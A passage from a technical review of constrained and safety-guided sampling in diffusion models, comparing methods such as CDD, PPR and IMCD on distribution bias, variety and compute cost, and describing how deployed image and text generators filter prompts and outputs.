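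FUDGE with a final check would do better than CDD at the 3.0 threshold and nearly as well at the others. But only 6 of FUDGE's molecules were both new and within the strictest threshold, compared with 36 for CDD and 21 for the unguided model. CDD's molecules also scored higher on average for drug-likeness, with 0.63 at the strictest threshold compared with 0.48 for FUDGE.

It is surprising that a surrogate for the scorer led to no errors in more than 3,000 molecules, since a surrogate that is off by even 0.1 should occasionally let a molecule slightly exceed the limit. Small molecules may be easy to score, or the solver may push them well within the limit. The program might also have used the real scorer to decide when to stop, as Christopher and colleagues propose in their appendix. The description of the experiment doesn't settle this.

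Scoring the molecules separately with RDKit reveals where the surrogate fails to match RDKit's score, but not where RDKit itself is wrong. RDKit estimates difficulty from a molecule's complexity and the fragments it contains. The estimate is meant for drug-like molecules, and those in QM9 are much smaller than most drugs. Because the surrogate learned from RDKit's scores, if RDKit underestimates the difficulty of a certain ring, the surrogate probably does too, and the molecule will pass both checks. Finding that error would require a chemist to test the molecule in a laboratory.

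### Steering away from Mickey Mouse

Zampini and colleagues applied a learned filter to images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of the cartoon mice Mickey Mouse and Jerry (from *Tom and Jerry*), without labels to distinguish them. They also trained a classifier to recognise Mickey as the protected character. The training set for both models contained 8,000 images, split evenly between the two characters.

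The classifier converts each image into 512 numbers before classifying it. The researchers reduced these to two with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most between images. In these two dimensions, images of Mickey and Jerry form separate clusters. If the classifier gives a high probability of Mickey during sampling, the solver changes the latent until the decoded image lies close enough to the centre of the Jerry cluster.

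| Method | Images of Mickey Mouse | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional model | 33% | 61.2 |
| Projected Diffusion Models | 29% | 75.3 |
| Correction through the decoder | 10% | 65.1 |

The conditional model produced Mickey in 33% of its images, although its conditioning was meant to prevent this. The correction lowered the rate to 10%, with a small loss of quality as measured by FID (lower is better). The version published at NeurIPS 2025 keeps both percentages from the first version and adds the middle row. Projected Diffusion Models could not produce reasonable images at full size, so the researchers ran them at 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged the results, which makes them a weak baseline.

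Zampini and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to the classifier's limited accuracy. That can be the full explanation only if the classifier is rather poor. If it missed one Mickey in ten, and the correction always worked when triggered, about 3% of the images would still show him. To leave 10%, it would have to miss three in ten, even though the clusters are well separated.

The correction itself can also fail. An image can reach the right point on a two-dimensional plane while its other features still resemble Mickey. Recognising a character is also harder in a blurred early image than in a finished one. In the first version, the correction acts only in the early stages. Denoising then continues "without further intervention" and could bring back the round black ears. A final check that discards flagged images would catch some of these cases with little extra computation.

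It is unclear from the main text who or what counted the images. If the classifier had also done the counting, as in the toxicity experiment, the figure might have been closer to zero. The 10% is perhaps more useful because it shows how many violations can remain when the final count uses a different test from the stopping rule.

The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of copyright. Jerry is a protected character too, so a correction that turns Mickey into Jerry replaces one possible infringement with another. The Mickey of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, however, has been in the public domain in the United States since 2024. The classifier has classes only for Mickey and Jerry. Whether an image infringes copyright also depends on how people use it and on the country's law, neither of which the classifier can determine from the pixels.

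### Removing unsafe examples from the denoiser

Some recent safety methods for image models need neither a classifier nor a solver. One is the *safe denoiser*, which defines unwanted content by a set of examples. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and later extended it to flow matching. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) explains the idea and adapts it to text.

The method divides the training data into a large safe set and a small unsafe set. Its target is the constrained distribution, with "safe" as the constraint. The ordinary denoiser's estimate is an average over possible clean samples. If $\pi$ is the probability that the current noisy sample came from an unsafe one, the average has two parts:

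$$D_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{safe}} + \pi\,D_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe part gives

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D_{\text{all}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The sampler moves the ordinary estimate away from the unsafe one, and moves it further when the current sample is more likely to become unsafe. For a single pixel with an ordinary estimate of 0.4, an unsafe estimate of 0.9 and $\pi = 0.2$, the weight is 0.25 and the safe estimate is 0.4 − 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.275. If $\pi$ is close to zero, the correction almost vanishes, so harmless images should change very little.

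With the exact weight, the method needs no threshold or penalty, and it has no classifier whose errors a solver could exploit. But the exact weight cannot be computed in practice because, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out, its denominator requires a comparison with nearly all the safe training data at every step. Developers have to approximate the weight, and the proof that the samples follow the safe distribution applies only to the exact version.

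In a masked text model, the forward process never changes a visible token, so a draft has zero probability of coming from an unsafe example if even one visible token differs from the token in the same position in that example. A filter that uses this exact probability would therefore block copies of the listed texts but miss paraphrases. Catching paraphrases requires a looser measure of similarity, such as the distance between word embeddings, which reintroduces a learned proxy with its own errors.

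Safe Latent Diffusion, an earlier method for Stable Diffusion, uses a written list of unwanted concepts instead of examples. The network makes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for the list, and the sampler steers the latent away from the second. A developer can write such a list in minutes, but it covers only the images that the network associates with its words.

These methods are all forms of guidance, so unlike a solver with a stopping rule, they can't guarantee even that a particular classifier will approve the result. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that existing training-free methods couple the parts of safety control too tightly, and proposes making the intervention an explicit control process that depends on the current state of the sample.

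The choice of examples, a description or a classifier to define the constraint also determines what counts as remaining harm. The classifier that guided CDD also produced its rate of zero, while the 10% in the Mickey Mouse experiment is based on counting a single character, so the two figures don't show which method is safer. To compare such methods, researchers would have to run them on the same generator with the same prompts, including prompts written to defeat them, and have the outputs judged by people or by a classifier that none of the methods used.

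## Measurements of how constraints change the distribution of outputs

A sampler whose outputs all pass the test can still produce them in the wrong proportions. The standard for comparison is the constrained distribution, which is the result of discarding every sample that fails. Thimmaiah and colleagues extend this standard to the sequence of denoising steps a text sampler takes, and call the sampler unbiased if it keeps the relative probabilities of all sequences that end in a passing text.

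Projection can fail to reproduce the target distribution, which is the model's original distribution restricted to outputs that satisfy the constraint. Suppose a model draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rule requires at least 0.8. Discarding failures and projecting the finished number both reduce the violation rate to zero, but they give different distributions. Discarding leaves numbers spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9. Projecting moves everything below 0.8 to exactly 0.8, so 80% of outputs have that one value and the average is 0.82.

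Projecting inside the sampling loop can remove most of this bias. Suppose the sampler moves up or down at random in steps of 0.01, and a projection returns it to the nearest endpoint whenever it leaves the range from 0.8 to 1. In the long run it visits each of the 21 possible positions equally often, so only 4.8% of outputs are exactly 0.8. With steps of 0.001, the share is 0.5%.

This works only if the sampler can reach every part of the feasible set in small steps. *Conditional Diffusion Under Linear Constraints* (2026) gives an example with separate clusters. The data consist of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with 12.5% of the weight each, and (0, 5), with 75%. The rule is that both coordinates must be equal, so half the samples should end up at each of the first two points. But high noise hides which point a sample came from, so the denoiser's estimate is the average of the data, (0,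 3.75). The nearest point on the line of equal coordinates is (1.875, 1.875), so the sample drifts towards the (1, 1) end. The point (0, 5) causes this drift, although it breaks the rule and should have no influence.

Projection keeps the sample on the line but doesn't correct the drift along that line. In the paper's experiment, the two clusters end up with the wrong weights and spread towards the heavier one. Starting the constrained process at a lower noise level recovers the intended clusters. A line is a convex set with an exact projection, so a guarantee of feasibility for convex sets does not ensure the correct proportions.

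### The exact correction

The correct direction for each step comes from the Bayes' rule formula behind guidance, with "the clean sample passes" as the property. If $h_t(x_t)$ is the probability that the clean sample behind a noisy sample $x_t$ passes, and $p_t^C$ is the density of noisy samples whose clean originals pass, the formula becomes

$$\nabla \log p_t^C(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log h_t(x_t)$$

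The *constrained score* is the ordinary score plus a term that points towards samples more likely to pass. Mathematicians call this construction Doob's h-transform, and *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* uses it to define the process that its guidance has to approximate. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) applies the same correction to rewards, and argues for sampling from the conditional distribution instead of maximising the reward.

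For example, suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the clean value must be at least 1.

| Noisy value | Chance that the clean value passes | Exact correction to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.11 |

Projecting the noisy value would move 0 up to 1 and leave 2 and 4 unchanged. The exact correction also acts at 2, where half the possible clean values would fail, and shrinks as failure becomes less likely. When the noise is simply added, as here, the correction equals the average of the passing clean values minus the average of all clean values, divided by the noise variance. At a noisy value of 2, the passing values average 1.56 and all values average 1.

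$h_t$ depends on every clean sample that could have produced the noisy one, but the denoiser estimates only their average. An average of 1 could mean that all the clean samples are at 1 and pass, or that half are at 0 and fail.

One can estimate $h_t$ by finishing the sampling loop many times from the same noisy sample and counting the passes. In a comparison in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, a method of this kind needed five million denoiser calls to obtain 5,000 finished samples. The paper's own method trains a small network on noisy versions of labelled data, which requires no denoiser calls. But this network learns the probability of passing for real data, which differs from the probability for the model's outputs if the denoiser is imperfect. The direction it learns is also approximate. For images of the handwritten digit 3, its average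 cosine similarity to a reference computed from finished samples was 0.47 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated directions score about 0.

### Projecting through the denoiser

In *Predict-Project-Renoise*, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) approximate the constrained distribution at each noise level without computing $h_t$. They compare three things that a sampler could project:

- **The noisy sample.** The constraint describes clean data, so its value on a noisy sample may mean little. Projected Diffusion Models (PDM) work this way.
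- **The clean estimate.** The constraint makes sense here, but the solver can change the estimate into something unlike the data. If a weather map has to match a temperature reading at one station, the solver can change that single grid point and leave a spike.
- **The noisy sample, judged by its clean estimate.** The solver changes $x_t$ until the denoiser's estimate satisfies the constraint. Since the denoiser has learned to produce realistic maps, it adjusts the temperatures around the station as well.

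Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR) uses the third approach. After an ordinary denoising step, it projects through the denoiser, then adds fresh noise to the resulting clean estimate to return it to the current noise level. It can repeat the projection and renoising $M$ times before moving on. Without the fresh noise, the procedure would be deterministic and settle at fixed points of the projection. The noise serves the same purpose as the random steps in the example with 21 positions.

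An ideal version of this cycle draws a clean sample from those that could have produced $x_t$ and that pass the test, in proportion to their probability, and then adds noise. As their main proposition, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe prove that repeating this cycle converges to the correct constrained distribution at that noise level from any starting point.

PPR can't make that random draw, so it uses a single projected estimate instead. The paper bounds the resulting error:

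$$W_2\big(q_M,\, p_t^C\big) \le (\alpha_t L_t)^M\, W_2\big(q_0,\, \tilde p_t\big) + \frac{\Delta_t}{1-\alpha_t L_t}$$

The distance $W_2$ measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into another. PPR starts from $q_0$, reaches $q_M$ after $M$ repetitions and would eventually converge to $\tilde p_t$. Here $\alpha_t$ is the scaling factor in the forward process, $L_t$ bounds how much a change in the noisy sample can change the projected estimate, and $\Delta_t$ is the largest error from using one estimate in place of a random draw.

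If $\alpha_t L_t = 0.5$ and $\Delta_t = 0.1$, each repetition halves the first term, but the second stays at 0.2 however long the procedure runs. $\Delta_t$ is small when the passing candidates lie close together, but large when a robot could still go left or right around an obstacle, because one estimate can't represent both routes. The bound requires $\alpha_t L_t$ to be below 1, a condition the researchers checked numerically on two-dimensional data.

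### Results on curves, a chaotic equation and weather

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe compared generated points with the constrained distribution in two dimensions, where rejection sampling can supply reference points. They used two data distributions and 12 random constraints, each requiring samples to lie on a set of curves. They pooled the generated and reference points, linked each point to its nearest neighbours, and measured the share of links that joined a generated point to a reference point. This share should be 0.5 if the two distributions match.

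The second test uses the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models flame fronts and has chaotic solutions. The constraint fixes the sine of the solution at the first, middle and last of 128 time steps. The equation is deterministic, so a good sample should closely follow the true solution. The error against that solution therefore stands in for the error in the distribution.

| Method | How it applies the constraint | Curves: passing | Curves: neighbour share | Equation: passing | Equation: error |
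|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Projects through the denoiser, adds noise | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% | 0.50 |
| HDC | Projects the clean estimate, adds noise | 30.3% | 0.375 | 0% | 1.15 |
| CPS | Projects the clean estimate | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0% | 1.18 |
| MMPS | Guidance | 3.6% | 0.340 | 1.0% | 0.83 |
| DPS | Guidance | 1.0% | 0.279 | 0% | 1.09 |
| Trust Sampling | Adjusts the noisy sample through the denoiser, adds noise | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0% | 0.61 |
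| PDM | Projects the noisy sample | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.14 |

PPR satisfies the constraints far more often than the other methods. But on the curves, its distribution is no closer to the target than those of HDC and CPS, which project the clean estimate directly. All three have a neighbour share well short of 0.5. Raising the number of solver steps per projection from 8 to 32 didn't improve that share, which fits the theory, since a better solver doesn't remove the error from using a single estimate.

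PPR also has the lowest error on the equation. A variant that directly projected the clean estimate produced trajectories with abrupt jumps. Without added noise, the samples diverged.

A method whose outputs satisfy a constraint more often doesn't necessarily come closer to the right distribution. Averaged over this constraint and two easier ones, PDM's outputs passed 56.9% of the time and DPS's only 11.0%, but their distribution errors were almost equal, at 1.21 and 1.24.

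The third test uses Appa, a model that generates 24 hours of global weather, with about 100 million values for each hour. The constraint requires the weather at noon to match a recorded state. For temperature near the ground, the average of 32 PPR samples was off by 1.40 degrees, compared with 1.54 for MMPS and 3.00 or more for the other methods tested. The test didn't include PDM.

The PPR samples were also too similar to one another. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, the ratio of the spread among samples to the error of their average is 1. For ground temperature, the ratio was 0.59 for PPR and 0.75 for MMPS, and for sea-level air pressure it was 0.65 and 0.84. PPR gives the more accurate forecast but understates the uncertainty more, as one would expect when a single estimate replaces a random draw.

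PPR also needs a constraint with a gradient, so it can't work directly with a black-box filter. The experiments cover only constraints that require exact values. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe leave inequalities, such as "at least 0.8", to future work.

### Projecting only when the sample strays

Two studies from 2026 question correcting at every step, for different reasons. Trupin and Xue (2026), in *Enforcing Constraints in Generative Sampling via Adaptive Correction Scheduling*, ask whether a sampler can get the same result with fewer projections. They agree with PDM's developers that a single projection at the end comes too late, because the model computes each step from the current sample. If the sample has left the feasible set, later steps start from points that a constrained run would never have reached.

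The scheduler has a fixed budget of projections. After each step, it measures how far the sample violates the constraints and projects the sample only if the violation exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many steps and projections remain. With 40 steps and 10 projections left, the threshold is the 75th percentile of violations over the last 40 steps of earlier calibration runs.

Trupin and Xue tested the scheduler on PDM's robot-path sampler, leaving the model and the projection unchanged. Their score is 0 for projecting after every update and 1 for projecting only at the end. With a quarter of the projections, the adaptive schedule scored 0.288, keeping 71.2% of the benefit of projecting after every update, while even spacing scored 0.486, keeping 51.4%.

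In six artificial settings, adaptive timing also gave better paths in 85% to 90% of paired comparisons. Its effect on the final sample was less consistent. For rotations, the final sample's average distance from the endpoint of the fully projected run fell from 0.509 with even spacing to 0.111 with adaptive timing, but for combined rotations and movements it rose from 0.169 to 0.201.

The study uses the sampler that projects at every step as its reference throughout and treats it as correct by definition. In the artificial settings, the main path score adds up the violations along the sampling path, so projecting after every step is bound to do best. The results show that many projections are unnecessary for reproducing PDM's behaviour. They don't measure whether that behaviour matches the constrained distribution, so a copy of a biased sampler that needed less compute would score just as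 well.

### Training inside the sampling loop

The second objection is that correction moves the sample into regions the denoiser was not trained on. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, point out that ordinary training uses noisy versions of real data. At low noise, these almost satisfy the constraint, while samples inside the sampling loop can still violate it.

IMCD runs the whole sampling loop during training, starting from pure noise. It measures the constraint violation in the final sample and passes the gradient back through every step to a small set of added weights. A network also learns how strongly to apply the constraint's gradient at each noise level. Training still includes the ordinary denoising loss to keep the model close to the data.

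One experiment generates 100-frame films of ten balls bouncing in a box. The balls must not overlap or leave the box, and since they lose no energy, their total kinetic energy should barely change between frames. The comparison includes MPGD, which applies the constraint's gradient only during sampling.

| Method | Frames with overlapping balls | Largest movement between frames | Largest change in energy |
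|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 39.82% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MPGD, 50 steps | 0% | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| MPGD, 200 steps | 0% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| IMCD, 50 steps | 0.01% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Real simulation | 0% | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With 50 steps, MPGD avoids every overlap by making the balls jitter, and the largest change in energy is about 100 times that in the real simulation. The violation rate doesn't capture this distortion. Almost all of it disappears with 200 steps, so correction during sampling doesn't have to produce unnatural motion. Using fewer steps requires larger corrections, which disrupt the motion more.

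The researchers also predicted traffic three seconds ahead, generating six futures per scene. On a merging road, the main vehicle left the road in 9.03% of futures without a constraint, 3.78% with MPGD and 0.30% with IMCD.

Both methods reduced variety by about the same amount. The largest distance between the vehicle's final positions across the six futures fell from 2.75 to 1.92 with MPGD and 1.91 with IMCD. Some loss of variety is correct, since the constrained distribution excludes futures that leave the road. But at one intersection, the vehicle left the road or collided in at most 2.9% of the unconstrained futures, and both methods still reduced the distance by 29%, from 4.44 to 3.17. Removing so few futures is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, so both methods probably also pull acceptable futures closer together.

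Liang and colleagues could check this by discarding the unconstrained model's failed outputs and measuring how varied the rest are. This would take little extra sampling because there are so few failures.

### Does repeated projection stay close to the model?

Christopher and colleagues write that sampling with repeated projection "remains closely aligned with the unconstrained score-based dynamics", because late projections make only small changes. Their theorems concern the distance to the feasible set, and small late projections don't rule out a large earlier shift. In the three-point example, the last projections can be tiny after the sample has drifted to the wrong cluster.

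They also write that their method maximises the probability of samples that conform to the data distribution. Maximising probability is a different goal from sampling. DINGO, for example, always returns the most probable legal string.

The better FID scores for correcting material images during sampling support only a narrower claim, that the loop helps the model absorb the change.

PDM's neighbour share on the curves, which directly compares its samples with the constrained distribution, was very poor at 0.002. However, a competing method's developers produced this result, using non-convex constraints, which PDM's guarantee doesn't cover. Only 1.4% of PDM's samples met the constraint, so the score reflects failed projections as well as any bias from successful ones. Liang and colleagues write that repeatedly projecting noisy samples can distort the denoising path, but their experiments didn't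 include PDM.

None of these measurements tests the claim where it should be strongest, with an exact projection and many small steps. Researchers could use the porosity task to do this by generating many unconstrained images, keeping those whose porosity is within a narrow band around the target, and comparing the sizes and shapes of their holes with those in corrected images.

### Lost variety and corrections to harmless outputs

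Outputs can lose much of their variety even when all of them satisfy the constraint. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* compares two ways of guiding a model that generates small photographs towards images with many red pixels. The exact correction, $\nabla h_t / h_t$, is generally large for samples that are unlikely to pass and small for those that are likely to pass. Some methods rescale it to the same size for every sample. In a batch of 64 images, both versions met the constraint every time, but the rescaled correction produced little besides red fields with a small object in them. The exact correction largely preserved what each image would have shown without guidance.

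In a separate test, giving every sample the same push while keeping the average push constant lowered the share of images that passed by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points, with similar image quality. An equal push is applied even to samples that don't need it and is too weak for those that do.

A sampler that keeps returning close variants of the same few molecules is of little use to a chemist who wants 100 candidates. In weather forecasting, a set of samples that is too narrow can leave out a storm that the unconstrained model could have generated.

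Correction can also change outputs that would have passed without it. If 10% of a model's texts would fail a filter, each passing text becomes about 1.11 times as likely in the constrained distribution, and its wording stays the same. But a solver that works on partly denoised drafts can rewrite a text that would have passed anyway. Cardei and colleagues measured average perplexity and coherence under toxicity constraints, but these averages may not reveal such changes if they affect a minority of texts. A direct test would run the sampler with and without correction from the same random noise and count the changes to texts that passed without correction.

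Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can push solutions away from the data. Even an unbiased sampler enforces the errors in its constraints, so if a toxicity filter wrongly flags a harmless sentence, the sampler will never produce that sentence.

Sometimes the user wants outputs from outside the model's distribution. In the lunar video task, for example, discarding failures would leave almost no samples, and those left would come from the model's rarest and least reliable outputs. For such requests, comparing the outputs with real or simulated examples that meet the requirement is more informative than comparing them with the constrained distribution.

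## Computing cost and use in deployed generators

Correcting a text during sampling can take far longer than generating it. In the toxicity experiment of Cardei and colleagues, the masked diffusion model takes 4.6 seconds per text without a constraint. Constrained Discrete Diffusion (CDD) at the strictest threshold raises the mean to 401 seconds, although half the texts finish in under ten.

### A minority of very slow texts

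The table gives running times in seconds for texts of 1,024 tokens. The diffusion model used 100 denoising steps instead of its usual 1,000, which brings its speed closer to GPT-2's. The last column compares each method's mean time with that of its uncorrected model.

| Method | Mean | Fastest quarter, at most | Median | Fastest three quarters, at most | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 | – |
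| GPT-2 with PPLM | 878 | 857 | 870 | 887 | 85× |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strongest setting | 1,482 | 1,480 | 1,480 | 1,484 | 144× |
| Masked diffusion | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | – |
| CDD, threshold 0.75 | 64 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 14× |
| CDD, threshold 0.50 | 231 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 50× |
| CDD, threshold 0.25 | 401 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 87× |

A typical text takes about five seconds longer to generate with CDD. Most texts probably need little or no correction, so the extra time presumably goes into scoring each draft with GPT-Neo, the much larger toxicity classifier.

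The slowest quarter of the texts accounts for nearly all of the mean time. At a threshold of 0.25, three quarters of the texts take at most 11.7 seconds each, which contributes less than 9 seconds to the mean of 401. The remaining quarter must therefore average at least 26 minutes. At a threshold of 0.75, the same calculation gives a minimum average of nearly four minutes. With the solver settings from the main toxicity experiment, a single correction can run for 1,000 rounds of ten gradient steps, or 10,000 forward and backward passes through GPT-Neo, and the sampler may start another correction at the next denoising step.

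PPLM and FUDGE each do a roughly constant amount of extra work per token, so almost every text takes about 15 minutes with PPLM and 25 with FUDGE. CDD is faster than both on average and much faster for a typical text. Cardei and colleagues write that CDD adds the least overhead of the controlled methods, which is true in seconds. But relative to each method's own uncorrected model, CDD's slowdown at the strictest threshold is slightly larger than PPLM's.

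A chat product can't leave one user in four waiting 26 minutes, so it would need a time limit and a rule for handling texts that still fail when time runs out.

### What the solver settings change

Cardei and colleagues tried 36 combinations of solver settings on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The mean running time ranged from 86 to 809 seconds across these combinations, while the median stayed between 12 and 18 seconds.

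Larger gradient steps saved the most time. Averaged over the other settings, the mean time fell from 481 seconds with a step size of 0.20 to 146 seconds with 0.80. Taking more gradient steps before each update of the multiplier and penalty raised the mean time from 139 seconds with 10 steps to 354 seconds with 50, so updating them often was faster than solving each round accurately. The starting penalty (1, 5 or 10) made no consistent difference.

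Faster settings can make the text less fluent. The combination with the lowest mean perplexity, 54.0, took 259 seconds on average, and Cardei and colleagues used it for their main experiment. The fastest combination took 86 seconds and had a mean perplexity of 68.9. Median perplexity was between 42 and 48 for every combination, so the loss of fluency is again concentrated in a minority of texts. With only 200 texts per combination, a few very bad ones can shift the mean considerably, and small differences between settings are not very informative.

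Starting the corrections later in the sampling loop also saves time. The paper states that more frequent correction takes longer, but also that running time falls as the "inspection frequency" increases. These statements are consistent if "inspection frequency" means the number of steps between corrections. Every text still passed in these tests, so this task does not require correction at every step, much as Trupin and Xue found for robot paths. Cardei and colleagues suggest that using fewer denoising steps or giving the solver a better starting point could save more time.

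### Generating again until the filter passes

The simpler alternative is to discard failing texts and generate new ones. If a share $p$ of texts passes and the attempts are independent, getting a passing text takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The next table combines the uncorrected model's violation rates with its running time of 4.6 seconds.

| Threshold | Texts that fail | Average attempts | Time with repeated generation | Mean time with CDD | CDD is faster if fewer than this share pass |
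|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 17.2% | 1.2 | 5.5 s | 64 s | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 23.2% | 1.3 | 6.0 s | 231 s | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 1.5 | 6.8 s | 401 s | 1.1% |

At the strictest threshold, repeated generation takes about 7 seconds, roughly a sixtieth of CDD's mean time. This figure excludes scoring each finished text, which takes only one pass through GPT-Neo per attempt. An operator can also generate several texts in parallel, whereas the gradient steps of a correction must run one after another.

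These figures are only a rough guide, because the violation rates come from texts of 100 tokens and the running times from texts of 1,024. Longer texts may fail more often because they have more room for an insult. But even if 90% of them failed, getting one that passed would take ten attempts on average, or only 46 seconds.

Differences between prompts are a bigger problem. Suppose texts pass 68% of the time for 99 prompts out of 100, but only once in 10,000 attempts for the other prompt. Averaged over all prompts, a passing text then takes about 101 attempts, or 466 seconds, which is longer than CDD's mean. Some prompts may almost never produce a passing text, so repeated generation needs a limit too.

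An operator could also combine the two methods, in this example by allowing ten attempts and correcting only the texts that still fail. Even if each correction took 26 minutes, the average would be about 23 seconds, because almost all the corrections would be for the one difficult prompt.

Correction has a clearer advantage over repeated generation when the model rarely meets the requirement by chance. In the task that puts a given word in a given position, the uncorrected model fails 97.5% of the time, so repeated generation would need 40 attempts on average, or about three minutes at 4.6 seconds each. CDD's repair for this task changes the token probabilities with a formula and needs no long search, so one corrected run should take little longer than an ordinary one. But the published timings cover only the toxicity task.

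A slow test slows down both correction and repeated generation. For the metamaterials of Zampini and colleagues, each round of simulator-based correction took about 30 seconds, and five took about two and a half minutes. The simulator ran on ordinary processors, and the researchers had not optimised it for speed. Each round simulates ten designs, which is about three seconds per design if they run one after another. Repeated generation also has to simulate every design, so it could test at most 50 in two and a half minutes. Correction is therefore faster if fewer than about one design in 50 would come close enough to the target by chance. A few minutes of computing is a short time for an engineer who then has to manufacture the design.

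Cardei and colleagues list the extra computation as one of two main limitations, and argue that it is justified when correctness matters more than speed, as in safety-critical or scientific work. Their timings support correction during sampling only when passing outputs are rare and the solver can reliably reach one. When two thirds of texts already pass a toxicity filter, an operator should first try regenerating the ones that fail.

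Heavy correction would also remove the speed that is a main attraction of diffusion language models. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag advertise text generation up to four times as fast as that of left-to-right models. Even CDD's smallest slowdown, a factor of 14, would more than cancel that advantage.

### How deployed generators enforce content rules

The model cards and developer documents that Google, Black Forest Labs and OpenAI published in 2025 and 2026 describe filters on training data, safety training, and checks on prompts and finished outputs. None describes a correction during sampling, though companies may use one in a hosted service without disclosing it.

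Google's model card for DiffusionGemma, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, specifies the recommended sampler's number of denoising steps, temperature, and rules for keeping tokens and stopping, but no content test. Google filtered the training data to remove child sexual abuse material, some personal information and other unsafe content. It then tested the model without safety filters and reports few policy violations. Google encourages developers to add safeguards that suit their products.

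Google's image generator Imagen 4 is a latent diffusion model. According to the *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025), Google removed unsafe and violent images from the training data and filtered the captions. The card adds only that later measures "may include production filtering", but Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* states that safety filters assess both uploaded and generated images.

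Black Forest Labs releases the weights of FLUX.2 [dev], an image generator based on flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* describes filtered training data, several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, and filters for prompts and finished images. The licence requires anyone who deploys the model to use filters or manual review, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do.

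In Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), an outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models and their competitors with nearly 4,000 prompts meant to elicit sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Human reviewers judged the results. Fine-tuning reduced the FLUX.2 models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and further tests suggested that ordinary moderation during deployment could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities. Black Forest Labs (2026) has since developed FLUX 3, which is designed to generate images and video and to predict actions.

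OpenAI also checks both prompts and outputs. *Sora 2* describes classifiers that examine the prompt before the system generates a video, and the video's frames and audio transcript afterwards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) gives figures for a similar system, in which a language model first checks the request. A second model, trained to reason about intent and content rules, then examines the inputs and the finished image.

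ChatGPT Images may not be a diffusion model. OpenAI (2025) described an earlier version, the image generator in GPT-4o, as autoregressive, unlike its diffusion model DALL·E. But checks on the prompt and the finished image work in the same way for either kind of generator, so the results are still informative. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the system card reports these overall outcomes for two versions of the new model and for their predecessor:

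| Outcome | Images 2.5, Sunburst | Images 2.5, Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked, no image | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

With Sunburst, the checks blocked about 95% of the cases that did not end in a safe image. These rates don't apply to ordinary use because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. Its automated labels can also be wrong, and the differences in unsafe images shown are too small to be statistically significant.

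In principle, correction during sampling could turn some of the blocked cases into safe images. This would help most when a harmless prompt produces a forbidden image, but a second attempt will often succeed then too. When the request is harmful, the operator may prefer to refuse. In the tests with sexual content, for example, Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts, and 10.4% led to a safe image.

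A check on the finished output can also use a stronger model. OpenAI's monitor can process the prompt and the image together, and it needs to run only once, on the final image. Inside the sampling loop, it would have to run on many unfinished images. If it returned only a decision, the solver would also need a surrogate or a gradient-free search method. The documents don't include the companies' reasons for choosing checks outside the loop, but the amount of computation and the quality of the checking model are plausible ones.

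### Who runs the sampler and chooses the test

A company that hosts a generator controls every denoising step, so it can apply a correction to all its users' requests. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that when weights are openly released, other people can run the model without safeguards in general. Filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model change the weights, so every copy starts out with their effects, whereas a solver is separate software that each operator has to choose to install.

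The operator also chooses what the solver enforces. In CDD, a constraint can be any function that scores a text, together with a threshold. The solver does not check whether the score measures something worth preventing. A government could, for example, train a classifier to recognise criticism of its policies and have the sampler rewrite lawful political speech until the score is low enough. An operator could also steer outputs towards something harmful by reversing the inequality, which makes the solver search for a property instead of avoiding it.

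Commercial services already give their customers part of this choice. Developers who use Imagen through Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, can choose how strict its filter is or turn off all the optional filters. Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust its filters for some categories, such as gore. These settings determine which outputs a service blocks. If the service corrected outputs during sampling, the settings would also determine how it changes them.

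A rewrite is harder for the user to notice than a block. Someone who receives no image knows that the service withheld something, but a fluent, corrected text looks like the model's ordinary answer. The user may never learn that a rule changed the text, or which rule it was.

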